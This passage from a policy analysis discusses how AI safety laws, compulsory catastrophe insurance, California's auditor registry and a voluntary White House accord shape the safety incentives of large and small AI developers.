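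A law's effect on safety also depends on which companies it covers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. A weak safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than no standard at all, perhaps because the creator leaves more of the safety work to the specialist once the law requires the specialist to do it. Suitable standards for both companies improve safety and performance. SB 315 avoids the backfiring effect by placing its duties on the creators, which are usually the larger companies.

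Compulsory insurance would turn more of the public benefit of safety into a private benefit for developers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends requiring the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through an insurer they own jointly. If the premiums reflected each developer's precautions, careful companies would pay less, and the developers that create the most risk would pay the most, whatever their size.

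### What can a registry or a voluntary accord add?

California's AB 1405 provides a public registry of auditors. A registry could make it harder for a lenient auditor to hide its record, which would raise the private benefit of passing an honest audit. But a registry alone does not make anyone commission an audit, and the fixed cost is still easier for large companies to bear, so any extra effort would probably come mostly from them.

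President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to AP, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary.

Signing the accord brings a company recognition and may help it avoid stricter laws. These private benefits are roughly the same whether the company hires a demanding auditor or a lenient one, so the accord gives it little reason to do more than the minimum. All six signatories are large, so any work the accord produces will raise large actors' share of the total. If one signatory quietly does less, the others may lose customers by keeping their promises, which is the problem the Illinois audits are meant to solve.
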